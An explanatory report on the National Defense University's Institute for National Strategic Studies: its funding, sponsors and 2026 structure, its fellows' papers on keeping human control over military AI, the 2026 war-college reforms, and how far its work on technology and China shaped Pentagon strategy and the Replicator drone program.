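# The Institute for National Strategic Studies and Pentagon thinking about AI

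## What the institute is and how the Pentagon commissions its research

The Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) is the research component of the National Defense University (NDU), the Pentagon's university for senior officers and officials, at Fort McNair in Washington. It dates from 1984. Its fellows write about rival states, alliances, weapons of mass destruction and new military technology, including artificial intelligence, mostly at the direction of Pentagon offices and military commands. It is separate from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, which has the same initials.

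NDU works under the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US officer and principal military adviser to the President and the Secretary of Defense. The Chairman commands no forces, and the Joint Staff prepares much of the Chairman's advice. The Secretary, who has used the title Secretary of War since September 2025, has a separate and mainly civilian staff, the Office of the Secretary. The combatant commands run operations. Each is a headquarters that directs US forces in one region, such as the Indo-Pacific, or for one function, such as cyber operations. INSS does research for the Chairman, the Secretary, their staffs and the combatant commands.

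In its 2026 account of its mission, INSS says it "shapes strategy, informs decisions, and mitigates risk". Evidence for such a claim can be graded by whether it shows access, uptake or influence. Access is a regular route by which research can reach a decision-maker, whether or not anyone uses it. Uptake is the visible use of an analysis in an official document, decision or course. Influence is a change in a decision or belief that would not have happened without the analysis.

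Suppose a combatant command asks INSS for a paper on AI in operational planning. INSS has access if the paper reaches the command in time, and there is uptake if a staff officer quotes it in the command's next planning guidance. But if the commander had settled on the software before asking for the paper, it had no influence. An hour's briefing, by contrast, can change a commander's mind without leaving a trace in any document. Access makes influence possible, but INSS has plenty of access by design because it is inside the Pentagon, so showing that it has access proves little about uptake or influence.

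### Legal basis

Federal law (10 U.S.C. 2165) makes the National Defense University part of the Department of Defense and lists INSS as one of the university's component institutions, alongside the National War College, the Eisenhower School and the other colleges. Closing INSS outright would therefore probably take an act of Congress, but the Pentagon decides its size, its leadership and nearly all of the subjects it studies.

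NDU is also a Chairman's Controlled Activity, an organization that answers to the Chairman but is not part of the Joint Staff itself. The Chairman governs it through an instruction, now numbered 1801.01F, that serves as the university's charter. An earlier version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Defense University Policy* (2010), required NDU to submit its budget documents to the Joint Staff for the Chairman's endorsement before they went to the Office of the Secretary. The Chairman also approved the number of NDU's personnel. The policy ranked teaching as the university's first priority, research second and outreach third.

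The 2010 instruction also required INSS to conduct strategic studies for the Secretary, the Chairman and the combatant commands, and required its Center for Strategic Research to advise the same officials through "studies, reports, briefings, and memorandums". This gave INSS formal access that an outside scholar has to earn, though the instruction did not require the Secretary or the Chairman to read what INSS sent them.

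By statute, NDU may accept research grants only from donors that award them competitively and exist mainly for scientific, literary or educational purposes, which rules out an ordinary defense contractor. Since 2016 the university has also counted as a federal laboratory for cooperative research agreements, so it can legally undertake joint projects with outside partners.

Congress has twice legislated on what INSS studies. In 1999 it ordered the institute to create the Center for the Study of Chinese Military Affairs (the China Center). In December 2025 it added the Center for Strategic Deterrence and Weapons of Mass Destruction Studies to the section of the U.S. Code on INSS. The *Center for Strategic Deterrence and Weapons of Mass Destruction Studies Act* (2025), a House bill from the same month, contained the same addition and listed the center's duties, including expert support to the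 Secretary. The section has no similar provision for AI, so any work INSS does on AI is there because the Pentagon or the institute's own leaders want it.

### A year of commissioned research

INSS takes its overarching themes from the President's National Security Strategy, the Secretary's National Defense Strategy and the Chairman's National Military Strategy. Each year it works out specific topics with its sponsors, which it calls "stakeholders". These are the Pentagon offices and commands that request, direct or pay for research. The agreed topics go into a research plan, fellows do the work and deliver it, and the year ends with a review.

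The themes are very general. INSS's *Research Topics*, an earlier list, had ten, including China, Russia, integrated deterrence, and disruptive technology, but none devoted to AI. The task under disruptive technology was to assess how the United States could use such technology to strengthen the joint force and how it could defend against adversaries who did the same. The annual talks with sponsors narrow such themes to studies that a fellow can finish in a year, and determine whether AI is included.

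Because INSS's research themes come from the national strategies, its research will tend to resemble official strategy even if no strategist reads it. This makes its influence harder to judge. If a paper on AI and deterrence matches the next National Defense Strategy, the paper may have helped shape that strategy, or both may draw on the previous one.

INSS says that senior officials direct over 90 percent of its fellows' research each year. The rest is divided among "special projects" requested by the Secretary or the Chairman, support to exercises and war games, and independent studies. This leaves less than a tenth of the research for questions that nobody in the Pentagon has asked. INSS does not define "directed," so it is unclear how much this limits fellows' choice of topics. An official might assign a question or approve one that a fellow proposed. INSS says it develops topics "in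 partnership" with its sponsors, which suggests some of both.

One version of the list of sponsors has sixteen entries. A nearly identical list, INSS's *Key Stakeholders*, has seventeen because it names the Secretary as well as the Office of the Secretary. Both lists include the Chairman, the Joint Staff, U.S. Forces Korea, and the commands for the Middle East (Central Command), Europe, the Indo-Pacific, cyber operations, space, special operations and nuclear forces (Strategic Command). They also include the Joint Special Operations Command, the Navy and the Marine Corps, but not the Army or the Air Force. Two smaller entries are the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, and the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, which speeds up the purchase of urgently needed equipment.

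INSS lists no office devoted to AI by name, though the entry for the Office of the Secretary could cover one. INSS calls the sponsors "recent and enduring" but gives no dates or topics, so readers cannot tell from the list which of them, if any, has asked for work on AI.

The last detailed figures on INSS's size come from a May 2022 fact sheet, which listed 47 people, about $4 million in directly funded labor and about $3.2 million that sponsors reimbursed. INSS's 2026 descriptions of itself contain no comparable totals. Sponsors covered roughly 44 percent of the two sums together in 2022, far less than the 90 percent of research that officials now direct. The two percentages come from different years and measure different things, but the gap suggests that many of the officials who set INSS's topics do not pay for the research out of their own budgets.

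### Where AI falls in the 2026 structure

INSS has reorganized more than once in recent years. It formerly consisted of a publishing house, NDU Press, and three research centers: the China Center, a center on weapons of mass destruction, and the Center for Strategic Research, which covered broad security questions for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff and the commands. A later description, written after the Secretary's title changed to Secretary of War, lists four research centers. By 2026 the institute had organized its research into five programs: Critical Threats, Defense Industrial Base, Future Warfare, Homeland Defense and Military Alliances. Denise Natali is the director in both the oldest and the newest of these accounts.

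INSS's statement of purpose changed along with its structure. It used to list research supporting NDU's academic work first and support to the Secretary, the Chairman and the commands second. The 2026 version opens with giving the joint warfighter "decisive strategic advantage" through research and wargames that Pentagon offices sponsor. It does not mention the teaching duties that fellows had in the older account.

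AI belongs mainly to the Future Warfare Program. INSS lists the program's focus areas as disruptive technologies, cognitive warfare, non-kinetic engagement, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons systems, and weapons of mass destruction. None of the five program descriptions contains the words "artificial intelligence," so AI falls implicitly under disruptive technologies and autonomous weapons. Other programs presumably cover some of it too. Chinese military uses of AI, for example, would fit under Critical Threats, which covers the strategies and capabilities of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

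In 2025, AI had a more visible place at INSS, in the Center for Disruptive Technology and Future Warfare. According to INSS's *Disruptive Technology and Future Warfare* page, the center held its first major conference in early September, which suggests that it was then quite new. It may well have been the fourth center in the intermediate structure. INSS's *Center for Disruptive Technology and Future Warfare* lists AI and autonomous weapons first in the center's remit. Another INSS description gives five focus areas: biotechnology, directed energy (lasers and similar weapons), AI, autonomous technology and quantum technology.

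It was small for so wide a field. The director, James Giordano, was its only senior fellow. Five non-resident fellows covered warfighter optimization, autonomous systems, directed energy weapons, nanotechnology and cognitive technology, but none had AI as their title. INSS had other expertise on technology, notably T.X. Hammes, its distinguished fellow for technology and future conflict, who worked in the Center for Strategic Research.

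The technology center is missing from the 2026 list of INSS centers, although its page was still online in the middle of that year. INSS doesn't explain why, but the Future Warfare Program most likely absorbed it, since their responsibilities overlap heavily and both descriptions use the phrase "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons systems". According to INSS, Giordano was still speaking on the subject in February 2026, on a podcast of NDU's College of Information and Cyberspace. The Center for Strategic Research has also dropped off the list. The two remaining research centers, on China and on deterrence and weapons of mass destruction, are the two that Congress has written into law. That may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the Pentagon's legal freedom to reorganize INSS's work on AI whenever its priorities change, which it cannot do as easily with the other two subjects.

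### What direction by sponsors does to the research

The argument for this arrangement is that it keeps the research relevant to officials. An official who helped choose a question has a reason to read the answer, and the fellow knows from the start who needs it and for what. Academic research on AI often has neither advantage, so a university scholar may write a better paper on autonomous weapons that reaches nobody involved in decisions about buying or using them.

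The drawback is that sponsors leave some questions unasked. An office that has already committed itself to an AI system has little reason to commission a study of whether it should have. The technology center's own account of AI, a short web description from INSS, leaned the same way. It described AI as speeding up analysis and decision-making, supplying "actionable intelligence at machine speed" and multiplying the force of other weapons. It did not mention unreliable output or misplaced trust in a machine's advice, and the only danger mentioned in the center's mission was use by adversaries and competitors. The description does not bind the fellows, who may raise such problems in their papers, but it indicates which questions a sponsor would expect them to start from.

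Two features of the system reduce this problem. INSS has many sponsors with different interests, so the Joint Staff can request a critical study of something that a command or a service favors. The reserved tenth also lets the Secretary or the Chairman order a study that no other office wants. In both cases, a senior official still has to think of the question.

This arrangement also makes the institute hard to assess from outside. Studies written for a sponsor need not be published. INSS requires visiting fellows' manuscripts to pass internal peer review and then security and policy review, in which the Pentagon screens a text before release. The published papers are therefore only part of the institute's work, and outsiders cannot tell how large or how typical a part. A thin public record is to be expected whether the institute has great private influence or very little, so the unpublished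 studies are not evidence of either.

Records of the institute's oversight do little to show which study went to which official. In 2010 the Joint Chiefs of Staff required NDU to submit an annual report on the university and several other recurring reports on student numbers and on courses for generals, admirals and senior enlisted leaders, but no separate report on research. The presentations at NDU's *Board of Visitors Meeting* (2025), a session of the university's advisory board, covered accreditation, strategic initiatives, an organizational revision, and the budget, hiring and facilities, with no separate item on INSS's research. The review at the end of each research year would be the natural place to record who received each study, but INSS's public pages include no such review.

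There are, however, a handful of notices about events. In February 2025, INSS reported on its *Research and Commentary* page that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had sponsored a roundtable on deterring biological threats at the institute's center on weapons of mass destruction. The public record does not show how the agency used the results. On March 4, 2026, the China specialists Phillip Saunders and Joel Wuthnow spoke at the Pentagon about their book *China's Quest for Military Supremacy*, in a series run by the historical office of the Office of the Secretary. INSS put the audience at 180 people but did not name any of them.

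## What it publishes and teaches about AI

INSS's recent papers on AI keep returning to the problem of how commanders can stay in control of weapons and planning software that work faster than people can think. The main papers are by James Giordano, who ran the institute's technology center in 2025, and Elise Annett, a research fellow. They call their answer synthesized command and control, or SYNTHComm.

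Writers on the subject call a person "in the loop" if the machine must wait for approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Annett and Giordano add "near the loop," where the machine works within a limited niche and people step in or out as needed. The main Pentagon rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but people can still disagree about what that means in practice.

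### Four papers on human control

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (September 2025), Annett and Giordano argue that the directive has fallen behind the technology. They treat autonomy as a property of a system's particular functions, not of the whole system. A drone might classify radar signals without supervision but still need a person's permission to fire. They would therefore give software more latitude in gathering intelligence and sorting sensor data, but require "immediate human evaluation and approval" when it designates or attacks a target.

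SYNTHComm is based on the view that current systems cannot interpret intent or weigh moral consequences, so only a person can judge whether an attack is proportionate. Engineers write a system's basic logic, commanders set the limits of each mission, and supervisors in the field can halt the system at any time. The system must also flag its own errors early enough for someone to respond, and keep a record that investigators can audit.

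The two authors accept that human approval takes time, but argue that the delay allows better judgment. They don't estimate how long it would be or explain what should happen when there is no time for it, as when a ship has seconds to shoot down a missile. The paper contains no data, cases or tests. It cites seven works, two of them the authors' own, including the article they cite for the model, which was then still in press. Its formal recommendations are mostly administrative: the Pentagon should review the directive every two to three years, set up working groups in Cyber Command and other commands that use a lot of AI, and agree on common terms with allies and industry.

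By early 2026 their attention had moved from the weapon to the information that reaches the commander. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) described AI systems as "epistemic actors," a phrase highlighted in Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary. They meant that the software determines which data matter and which options a commander sees. If they are right, the software may already have narrowed much of the choice before a person approves the final decision.

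In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) proposed that the Pentagon recognize "decision-space," roughly the range of choices open to each side, as a separate domain of warfare. In her theory of military competition, a force that filters information, ranks its options and commits to one faster than its opponent can leave that opponent with only a few predictable responses.

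Annett argues that people should be in the loop for decisions that commit forces or risk escalation, on the loop where speed matters more, and near the loop to set thresholds and intent. Authority should shift among these positions as tempo and risk change. She also recommends building legal and policy limits into the software, judging systems by the quality of decisions they produce, and teaching officers how AI shapes what they perceive.

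Annett does not explain who would decide that authority should move. This is a serious gap because people would often have to make that decision when they had the least time. She also counts fast AI's ability to "compress opportunities for political intervention" as a source of power, but the same compression could leave a US president less time to stop a war. Annett acknowledges that faster tools do not lessen the risk of escalation, but she offers no historical case, wargame or reference to show that her arrangement would contain it.

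Two months later, *Controlling Command* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) was more cautious, warning that AI creates an "illusion of precision" that can weaken deliberation and moral restraint. The paper divided human control into three parts: where the person stands in relation to the loop, which tasks the person controls, and when the person can step in. An officer who approves a strike but had no part in choosing the target controls only one of those tasks, so "in the loop" alone describes the officer's control poorly.

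Annett and Giordano's recommendations were also stricter. They wrote that human oversight should remain essential to every final decision on lethal force, and that any system that proposes or carries out such force should log its decisions for independent human auditors. They also wanted the military to exclude from operational command any system that cannot show how it reached a decision. In January, they noted that the Pentagon was planning to put commercial models such as Grok on its networks. Researchers cannot yet reliably trace how a large language model arrives at an answer, so the rule could keep all such models out of targeting if it were strictly enforced. Annett and Giordano do not say how much explanation would be enough.

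The essay has more than two dozen notes and draws on moral philosophy, policy documents and Isaac Asimov's fiction, but it reports no incident, measurement or test of a military system. It makes few factual claims about rivals, and one of them is doubtful. It says that China declined in November 2024 to sign a declaration on human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the Reuters story it cites is headlined "Biden, Xi Agree That Humans, Not AI, Should Control Nuclear Arms." The authors use the episode to argue that China is less restrained than the United States. They also cite, apparently with approval, the political scientist Michael Horowitz's argument that insisting on real-time human intervention would make the technology useless. That argument is hard to reconcile with their own rule on lethal force.

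In May they took a position much closer to Horowitz's in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an opinion piece in Breaking Defense. They call the standard answer, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong." They argue that by the time the system requests approval, it has already positioned forces and ranked targets, which leaves the human few options. Requiring approval for each earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose writing the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights.

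They express this in signal-processing terms. A system's behavior is a spectrum, A(ƒ), where the frequency ƒ represents how often and how quickly something changes. Lasting goals and policy limits have low frequencies, and reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function, W(ƒ), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum, and the result, S(ƒ), is what the system actually does. An audio equalizer does much the same when it turns down the treble and leaves the bass alone.

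Suppose a commander sends drones to watch a port and forbids them to cross a nearby border. The border rule stays the same throughout the mission, so it would keep its full weight. Sudden course changes to escape jamming are high-frequency behavior, which W(ƒ) might permit over open water and damp near the border.

This is closer to an analogy than to a working model. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision or how to turn an order into a weighting function, and they report no simulation. They also use S(ƒ) inconsistently, defining it as the system's behavior in the text but using it for the supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram. They are now applying fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics in which a statement can be partly true, to represent control that people and machines share by degrees.

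Commanders usually state their intent broadly so that subordinates can apply it to events nobody foresaw. Engineers who turn that intent into constraints for the drones have to foresee much more. If they leave something out, the drones could obey every constraint and still do what the commander would have forbidden, possibly with nobody watching closely enough to notice.

Together, the four papers do not make clear what an officer should do when a machine proposes a strike. The September paper requires a person's approval and the April essay requires human oversight of the final decision, but the May essay shifts authority mainly to the system's design. These positions are compatible if approval remains as a last check on software that already has limits, but the Breaking Defense essay does not specify whether it remains. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, another paper on SYNTHComm, identifies passive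 oversight and diffuse responsibility as the most dangerous conditions, and a system that runs on intent written in advance could easily produce both.

The most practical version, *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, September 2026), applied SYNTHComm to the Army's standard planning process and assigned roles to commanders, staffs and AI systems at each stage. Planning is a sensible place to begin because staff officers have more time to question a draft plan than to question a target.

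### Authors and evidence

INSS lists its work on AI under two tags, "AI" and "Artificial Intelligence." By June 2026 the two lists held at least 20 different items, 19 of them from April 2025 or later. The only older one, *AI's Impact on War's Enduring Nature*, dates from December 2023. The tags may miss earlier work, but they suggest that INSS began writing regularly about AI only recently.

| Subject | Items |
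|---|---|
| Command, autonomy and human control | 6 |
| Biological weapons and their treaty | 3 |
| Cognitive and narrative warfare | 3 |
| Drones and unmanned systems | 2 |
| Great-power competition | 1 |
| AI and the nature of war | 1 |
| Security of defense research | 1 |
| Microelectronics | 1 |
| Iris-based digital identity | 1 |
| Havana syndrome | 1 |

The lists give titles and dates but no authors. Five of the 20 are the four papers above and the January paper, each written by Annett or Giordano, usually both. They also wrote the handbook chapter *SYNTHComm* (2026) and, with Murray, the September planning paper. All seven concern command and control, so they don't represent the whole, but INSS's published thinking on that subject comes largely from Annett and Giordano. INSS has other writers on military technology, notably T.X. Hammes on cheap autonomous weapons.

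Neither Annett nor Giordano works only on AI. When the September 2025 paper appeared, Annett worked in institutional research and accreditation at NDU, and by February 2026 she had become a research fellow. By May 2026 Giordano headed both INSS's center on deterrence and weapons of mass destruction and its program on disruptive technology and future warfare. INSS's list for the technology center in mid-2025 also covered cyborg soldiers, insect-sized drones and Havana syndrome, the unexplained illness that US diplomats and intelligence officers reported.

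Most of the output is short commentary. Of the five papers with known authors, three were brief online essays in the Strategic Insights series, one was a journal essay, and one was an opinion piece. NDU's repository describes Annett's February paper as a commentary. None of the 20 descriptions mentions an experiment, a survey, a dataset or a wargame. The pace of publication also suggests short commentary. Between November 17 and 24, 2025, INSS posted five more pieces on AI or closely related technology, with subjects ranging from brain-inspired computers to databases that can reason and act.

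*Strategic Assessment 2025*, which INSS listed in February 2026, is the only item clearly different in kind from the others. It reviews competition among the United States, China and Russia at mid-decade. INSS tagged it "AI," but the institute's description deals with the return of great-power rivalry and does not mention AI.

Commentary of this kind can still be useful to the Pentagon. Officers who use "autonomous" in three different senses will write bad requirements, and a short essay can point that out without any data. But finding out whether commanders would keep meaningful control under SYNTHComm requires data. INSS's published work on AI describes no test of this. The institute could run one by giving two groups of officers the same scenario, with one group using SYNTHComm and the other approving each strike as usual, and comparing their errors and delays.

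### Journals and classrooms

*Joint Force Quarterly*, which NDU Press publishes for the Chairman, has the strongest claim on senior officers' attention. Its third-quarter issue (2026) lists the Chairman, General Dan Caine, as publisher. Many of its authors work outside INSS. Wadle and Venable (2025), for example, wrote *Breadth or Depth*, on the teaching of military history, while at the Naval War College and the Air Command and Staff College. An article on AI in the journal is therefore not an INSS position. Strictly speaking, the papers on SYNTHComm aren't either, since their disclaimers attribute the views to the authors alone.

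*PRISM*, which published *Controlling Command*, has moved from NDU to the Irregular Warfare Center, another Pentagon organization. The Irregular Warfare Center (2025) announced its first edition of the journal in September 2025, and NDU now calls *PRISM* its former flagship journal. INSS lost a journal inside its own university, though its fellows can still submit to it like anyone else.

The spring 2026 issue of the Irregular Warfare Center's *PRISM* also gives officers who read Giordano and Annett competing arguments. In another article in the issue, Major Nelson Godbolt and three co-authors argue that jamming and lost communications may push armed forces toward fully autonomous weapons, whatever their current norms. A rule requiring a person to oversee each lethal decision fails if that person cannot communicate with the weapon.

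Teaching could matter more than any journal, because officers at NDU's colleges often go on to senior posts. In an older description of itself, INSS listed both teaching and research among its fellows' duties. But its public pages on AI list publications and events, not courses, so they do not show whether any class has read these papers or played a wargame based on them. The September 2025 technology conference, which was about adopting new technology and working with the defense industry, is not evidence of regular teaching either. The paper on the Army's planning process is probably the easiest to use in a classroom, since Army officers already learn that process at school.

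### The 2026 education reforms

Any influence the institute has through teaching now depends on an overhaul of professional military education, the schooling that officers receive throughout their careers. In March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's memorandum *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Our Senior Service Colleges* addressed the war colleges, which teach officers on the way to the highest ranks. A task force had 90 days to review the colleges' standards, faculty and curricula. The Department of War's *Task Force to Ensure Senior Service Colleges Focus on Building Warfighters* lists the National Defense University (NDU) among the institutions under review. NDU's interim plan includes AI-enabled wargaming and a National Warfighting Education Center.

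Hegseth followed the review with a memorandum on November 9, 2026. It contains 33 directives with immediate effect, according to Fletcher (2026), in *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'*. Parry (2026), in *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms*, gives the main provisions:

- Students will take standardized wargames or comprehensive examinations at the end of their courses.
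- Colonels and lieutenant colonels with recent command experience will fill new "Warfighter Chairs."
- Most full-time faculty at the senior colleges should have direct military or defense experience.
- New civilian faculty will get renewable three-year contracts instead of tenure.
- Schools will expand teaching on joint warfare, military history, national defense strategy and AI, with the larger curriculum changes due in the 2027–28 academic year.

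The military departments must report the first changes within 90 days, by early February 2027, and the schools must have the new assessments ready by early May. Hegseth might leave office before the plan is carried out, since members of both parties are seeking his impeachment, and a successor could drop it.

It is unclear whether the memorandum covers INSS's researchers. Press accounts describe orders to the senior and intermediate colleges and contract terms for newly hired civilian faculty, but don't mention INSS or research fellows. The contract terms would apply to the institute's fellows only if the Pentagon counts them as faculty, and even then current staff would keep their existing terms. According to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (2026), the department will judge the new contracts on teaching and on national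 security research, which could favor people who do both and make scholars nearing renewal less willing to criticize a Pentagon AI program.

Before the memorandum, Marcell, McAlpine and colleagues (2025) argued for reform in *The Urgency of Warfighting Renewal*, published in *Joint Force Quarterly*. They wrote that requirements unrelated to fighting, such as climate security and diversity initiatives, were crowding out the study of war. Hegseth adds that the colleges have drifted toward theory and ideology. The argument for examinations and wargames does not depend on that complaint, because a seminar grade may reward an officer who talks well, whereas in a wargame the officer has to make a decision and see its consequences.

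Critics say the reforms address the wrong weakness. In *The military needs strategic thinkers, not just operators*, Pollock (2026) argues that officers need to learn how to deter conflict and turn military power into lasting political advantage. War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, published a similar argument that war college graduates will soon hold posts where they must connect tactics to diplomacy, trade and domestic politics.

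Mackubin Owens, a retired Marine who taught at the Naval War College for nearly three decades, shares Hegseth's hostility to diversity programs, which makes him harder to dismiss as a partisan critic. In the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth and the future of professional military education* (2026), he argues that US forces already plan and fight campaigns well but often fail to connect their success to national policy. He also defends civilian professors, who stay long enough to build expertise that officers returning to operational units cannot match.

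The objection has some force for AI in particular. Law and policy matter as much as operations in deciding how much authority to give software and when a machine's speed might start an unintended war. A curriculum that adds AI mainly as a tool for planning attacks could neglect these questions. But the required wargames would be a good place to raise them, and the games could also give INSS the experimental evidence that its papers on human control lack.

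## Traces of its technology and China analysis in official strategy

The closest documented link between INSS and an official strategy is Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine Reserve officer who was a fellow at the institute from 2011 to 2024. In 2017 he went to work for Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis and helped with the National Defense Strategy that the Pentagon released in January 2018.

### Frank Hoffman and the 2018 strategy

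Hoffman was special assistant to the Secretary during 2017 and "worked on" the strategy, according to INSS's *Francis G. Hoffman*. GNSI's *Francis Hoffman, PhD*, a profile from the University of South Florida institute where he is now a fellow, extends the job into 2018 and describes his subject as "strategic matters." Neither profile attributes any passage of the strategy to him. RUSI's *Dr Frank Hoffman*, a profile from a British defense think tank, also lists him as special assistant to the Deputy Secretary in 2014, but it gives no details of that work, so it is not evidence that he influenced AI policy in that post.

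The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) covered AI only briefly. It listed AI and autonomy with robotics, hypersonic weapons and other technologies that would allow the United States to win future wars. In a later paragraph, the department promised to "invest broadly" in military uses of autonomy, AI and machine learning, and to apply commercial breakthroughs quickly. Neither passage gave a spending figure or discussed human control of weapons.

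Officials had plenty of reasons to include AI without prompting from INSS. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) recounts that in July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that less than two months later Vladimir Putin said whoever led in AI would rule the world. The essay on AI in INSS's list of Hoffman's selected publications dates from 2018, probably too late to affect the drafting, though he may have been discussing the ideas earlier.

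He was also not the main author. Elbridge Colby, then a deputy assistant secretary, was the lead official on the strategy, according to the Nixon Seminar's *Elbridge Colby*. The Association of the United States Army's *Defense Strategy Requires New Mindset* credits him with "a major role in writing" it. Hoffman himself said in the US Army War College podcast *The 2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) that the newest strategy's theory of how to succeed against China was founded on the 2018 document and Colby's writings.

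In the same conversation, Hoffman said that a Secretary of Defense had called him in in 2017 to discuss an article he had published in about 2016, while at INSS. The article proposed that the United States prepare to fight one major war alone and a second with allies, which would cost less than preparing to fight two alone. The Secretary "totally disagreed," arguing that the United States had always gone to war with allies, so a plan to fight alone made little sense and excused the allies from contributing. Under the 2018 summary, US forces would instead defeat one major power and deter aggression elsewhere.

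The meeting is unusually good evidence that INSS work reached the top of the Pentagon, since the Secretary took a fellow's article seriously enough to argue with him about it. But the Secretary rejected its main proposal, which is evidence against influence, at least on that point. Hoffman did not say whether the meeting had anything to do with his appointment. If it did, the article helped him get a role in writing the strategy even though it did not persuade the Secretary.

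It is doubtful how much of this came from the institute. Hoffman had spent decades in and around the Pentagon and had held political appointments under Presidents Clinton and Obama. Like Mattis, he was a retired Marine. He would have had most of these connections without INSS. The institute can reasonably be credited with giving him six years to write about strategy before he joined Mattis, and a post to return to afterward, but he did not necessarily bring its views with him. The strategy even complained that professional military education, which NDU provides, "has stagnated."

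He also called the framework of the 2026 National Defense Strategy "largely in sync" with an article he published in summer 2025. Both put defense of the homeland first. But he had left INSS by then, the article was about the size and missions of the force, and he did not claim that anyone had drawn on it.

### T.X. Hammes and Replicator

T.X. Hammes, INSS's specialist in technology and future conflict, has a stronger claim to have anticipated a Pentagon program. *The Future of Warfare* (Hammes, July 2014) contrasted "Small, Many, Smart" weapons with "Few & Exquisite" ones. His argument was mostly about cost. A hobbyist had flown a balsa and plywood model plane across the Atlantic in 2003 on less than a gallon of fuel. Underwater gliders that could patrol for weeks sold for about $100,000, so a country could buy 17,500 of them for the price of one Virginia-class submarine. Many cheap weapons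 would fail, he argued, but half a swarm might be enough to overwhelm a defense.

Hammes compared the Pentagon to the US Navy of the 1930s, which spent heavily on battleships just before aircraft carriers came to dominate naval warfare. He suggested buying 600 or 700 F-35 fighters instead of more than 2,400 and making up the difference with cheap, even disposable, systems.

Hammes developed the argument over several years, and not always through INSS. In January 2016 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published his *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, on "small, smart, and cheap weapons." Two months later *Joint Force Quarterly* ran another version, *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance*, which identified him as an INSS fellow. *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, his chapter in the institute's *Strategic Assessment 2020*,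 published in November 2020, argued that such weapons might come to dominate wars between great powers.

On August 28, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. In remarks quoted by Dougherty in *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems*, she said the United States still benefited from platforms that were "large, exquisite, expensive, and few," but had been too slow to use ones that were "small, smart, cheap and many." Six of those eight adjectives appear in Hammes's titles from 2014 and 2016, and he had arranged them in the same contrast.

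That is probably not a coincidence. But a nine-year-old phrase can reach a speechwriter through many different articles and briefings, and whoever uses it may not know where it began.

Aaron Sherman, the speechwriter, worked with Hicks on the Replicator launch speech almost every day for 19 days. In June 2026, he and Hicks published *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of the program with 130 notes. The paper traces the name Replicator to *Star Trek* and a Christopher Nolan film, but it gives no source for the adjectives and never mentions Hammes or INSS.

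They give most credit for the original concept to Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation. In June 2023 she recommended that senior leaders choose one ambitious capability and deliver it quickly, as an example to the rest of the department. Hicks thought of uncrewed systems because she had watched the armed services resist them for years. The Navy, for example, had turned its plan for a carrier-based strike drone into a refueling tanker. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China, had also recently asked for cheap autonomous systems.

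Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, was largely responsible for judging whether enough of them were ready. He is the political scientist whom Giordano and Annett cite on human control. Hicks and Sherman write that he had advocated this kind of change for a decade. He called it "precise mass," meaning large numbers of cheap but accurate weapons. His influence is a simpler explanation than Hammes's, because he had a similar idea at about the same time and was available when Hicks needed advice.

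A name's absence from a history with 130 notes is more informative than its absence from a speech or a strategy, which usually has no notes. The two authors were also willing to cite work from NDU, and used a 2015 National War College paper on the carrier drone and a *Joint Force Quarterly* article by Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who oversaw Replicator with Hicks. Still, they were writing about a small team they belonged to, and such accounts tend to credit colleagues over outside authors.

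Recent wars were also pushing the Pentagon in this direction. In a second speech, reported in the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), Hicks imagined flocks of drones "building on what we've seen in Ukraine." The Cipher Brief's *DoD’s Replicator Drone Concept Builds on Lessons Learned in Ukraine* quotes her making the same connection. A witness before a House Armed Services Committee panel called the initiative "perhaps lagging or reactive," since cheap drones had already proved effective in Nagorno-Karabakh, Ethiopia and Ukraine.

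Other analysts also took up these ideas early. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was working on robotic swarms in 2014. In an article that year, Hammes credited John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt with the idea of swarming drones, and Hoffman, his colleague at INSS, with a warning about the rising cost of US weapons.

Hicks also left out the most painful part of Hammes's argument, that the Pentagon should buy fewer fighters and reconsider its new bomber. She told reporters in November 2023 that Replicator would complement long-range weapons and "doesn't substitute" for them. In March 2024 she put its cost at about $1 billion over two years, too little to threaten many existing programs. In the Atlantic Council's *Small, smart, many and cheaper*, an interview from January 2024, Hammes claimed no credit for Replicator. He recalled that one of his 2016 proposals,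 for tiny drones that would set off an enemy's own fuel or ammunition, had found "little traction" with senior officers, though younger ones understood it. He blamed slow change on defense contractors, the Pentagon and Congress, which all had an interest in keeping current weapons.

Hammes probably helped to popularize the language that Hicks used, and he may have prepared some officers to accept the idea. Nothing in the record shows that the Pentagon would have acted differently without him.

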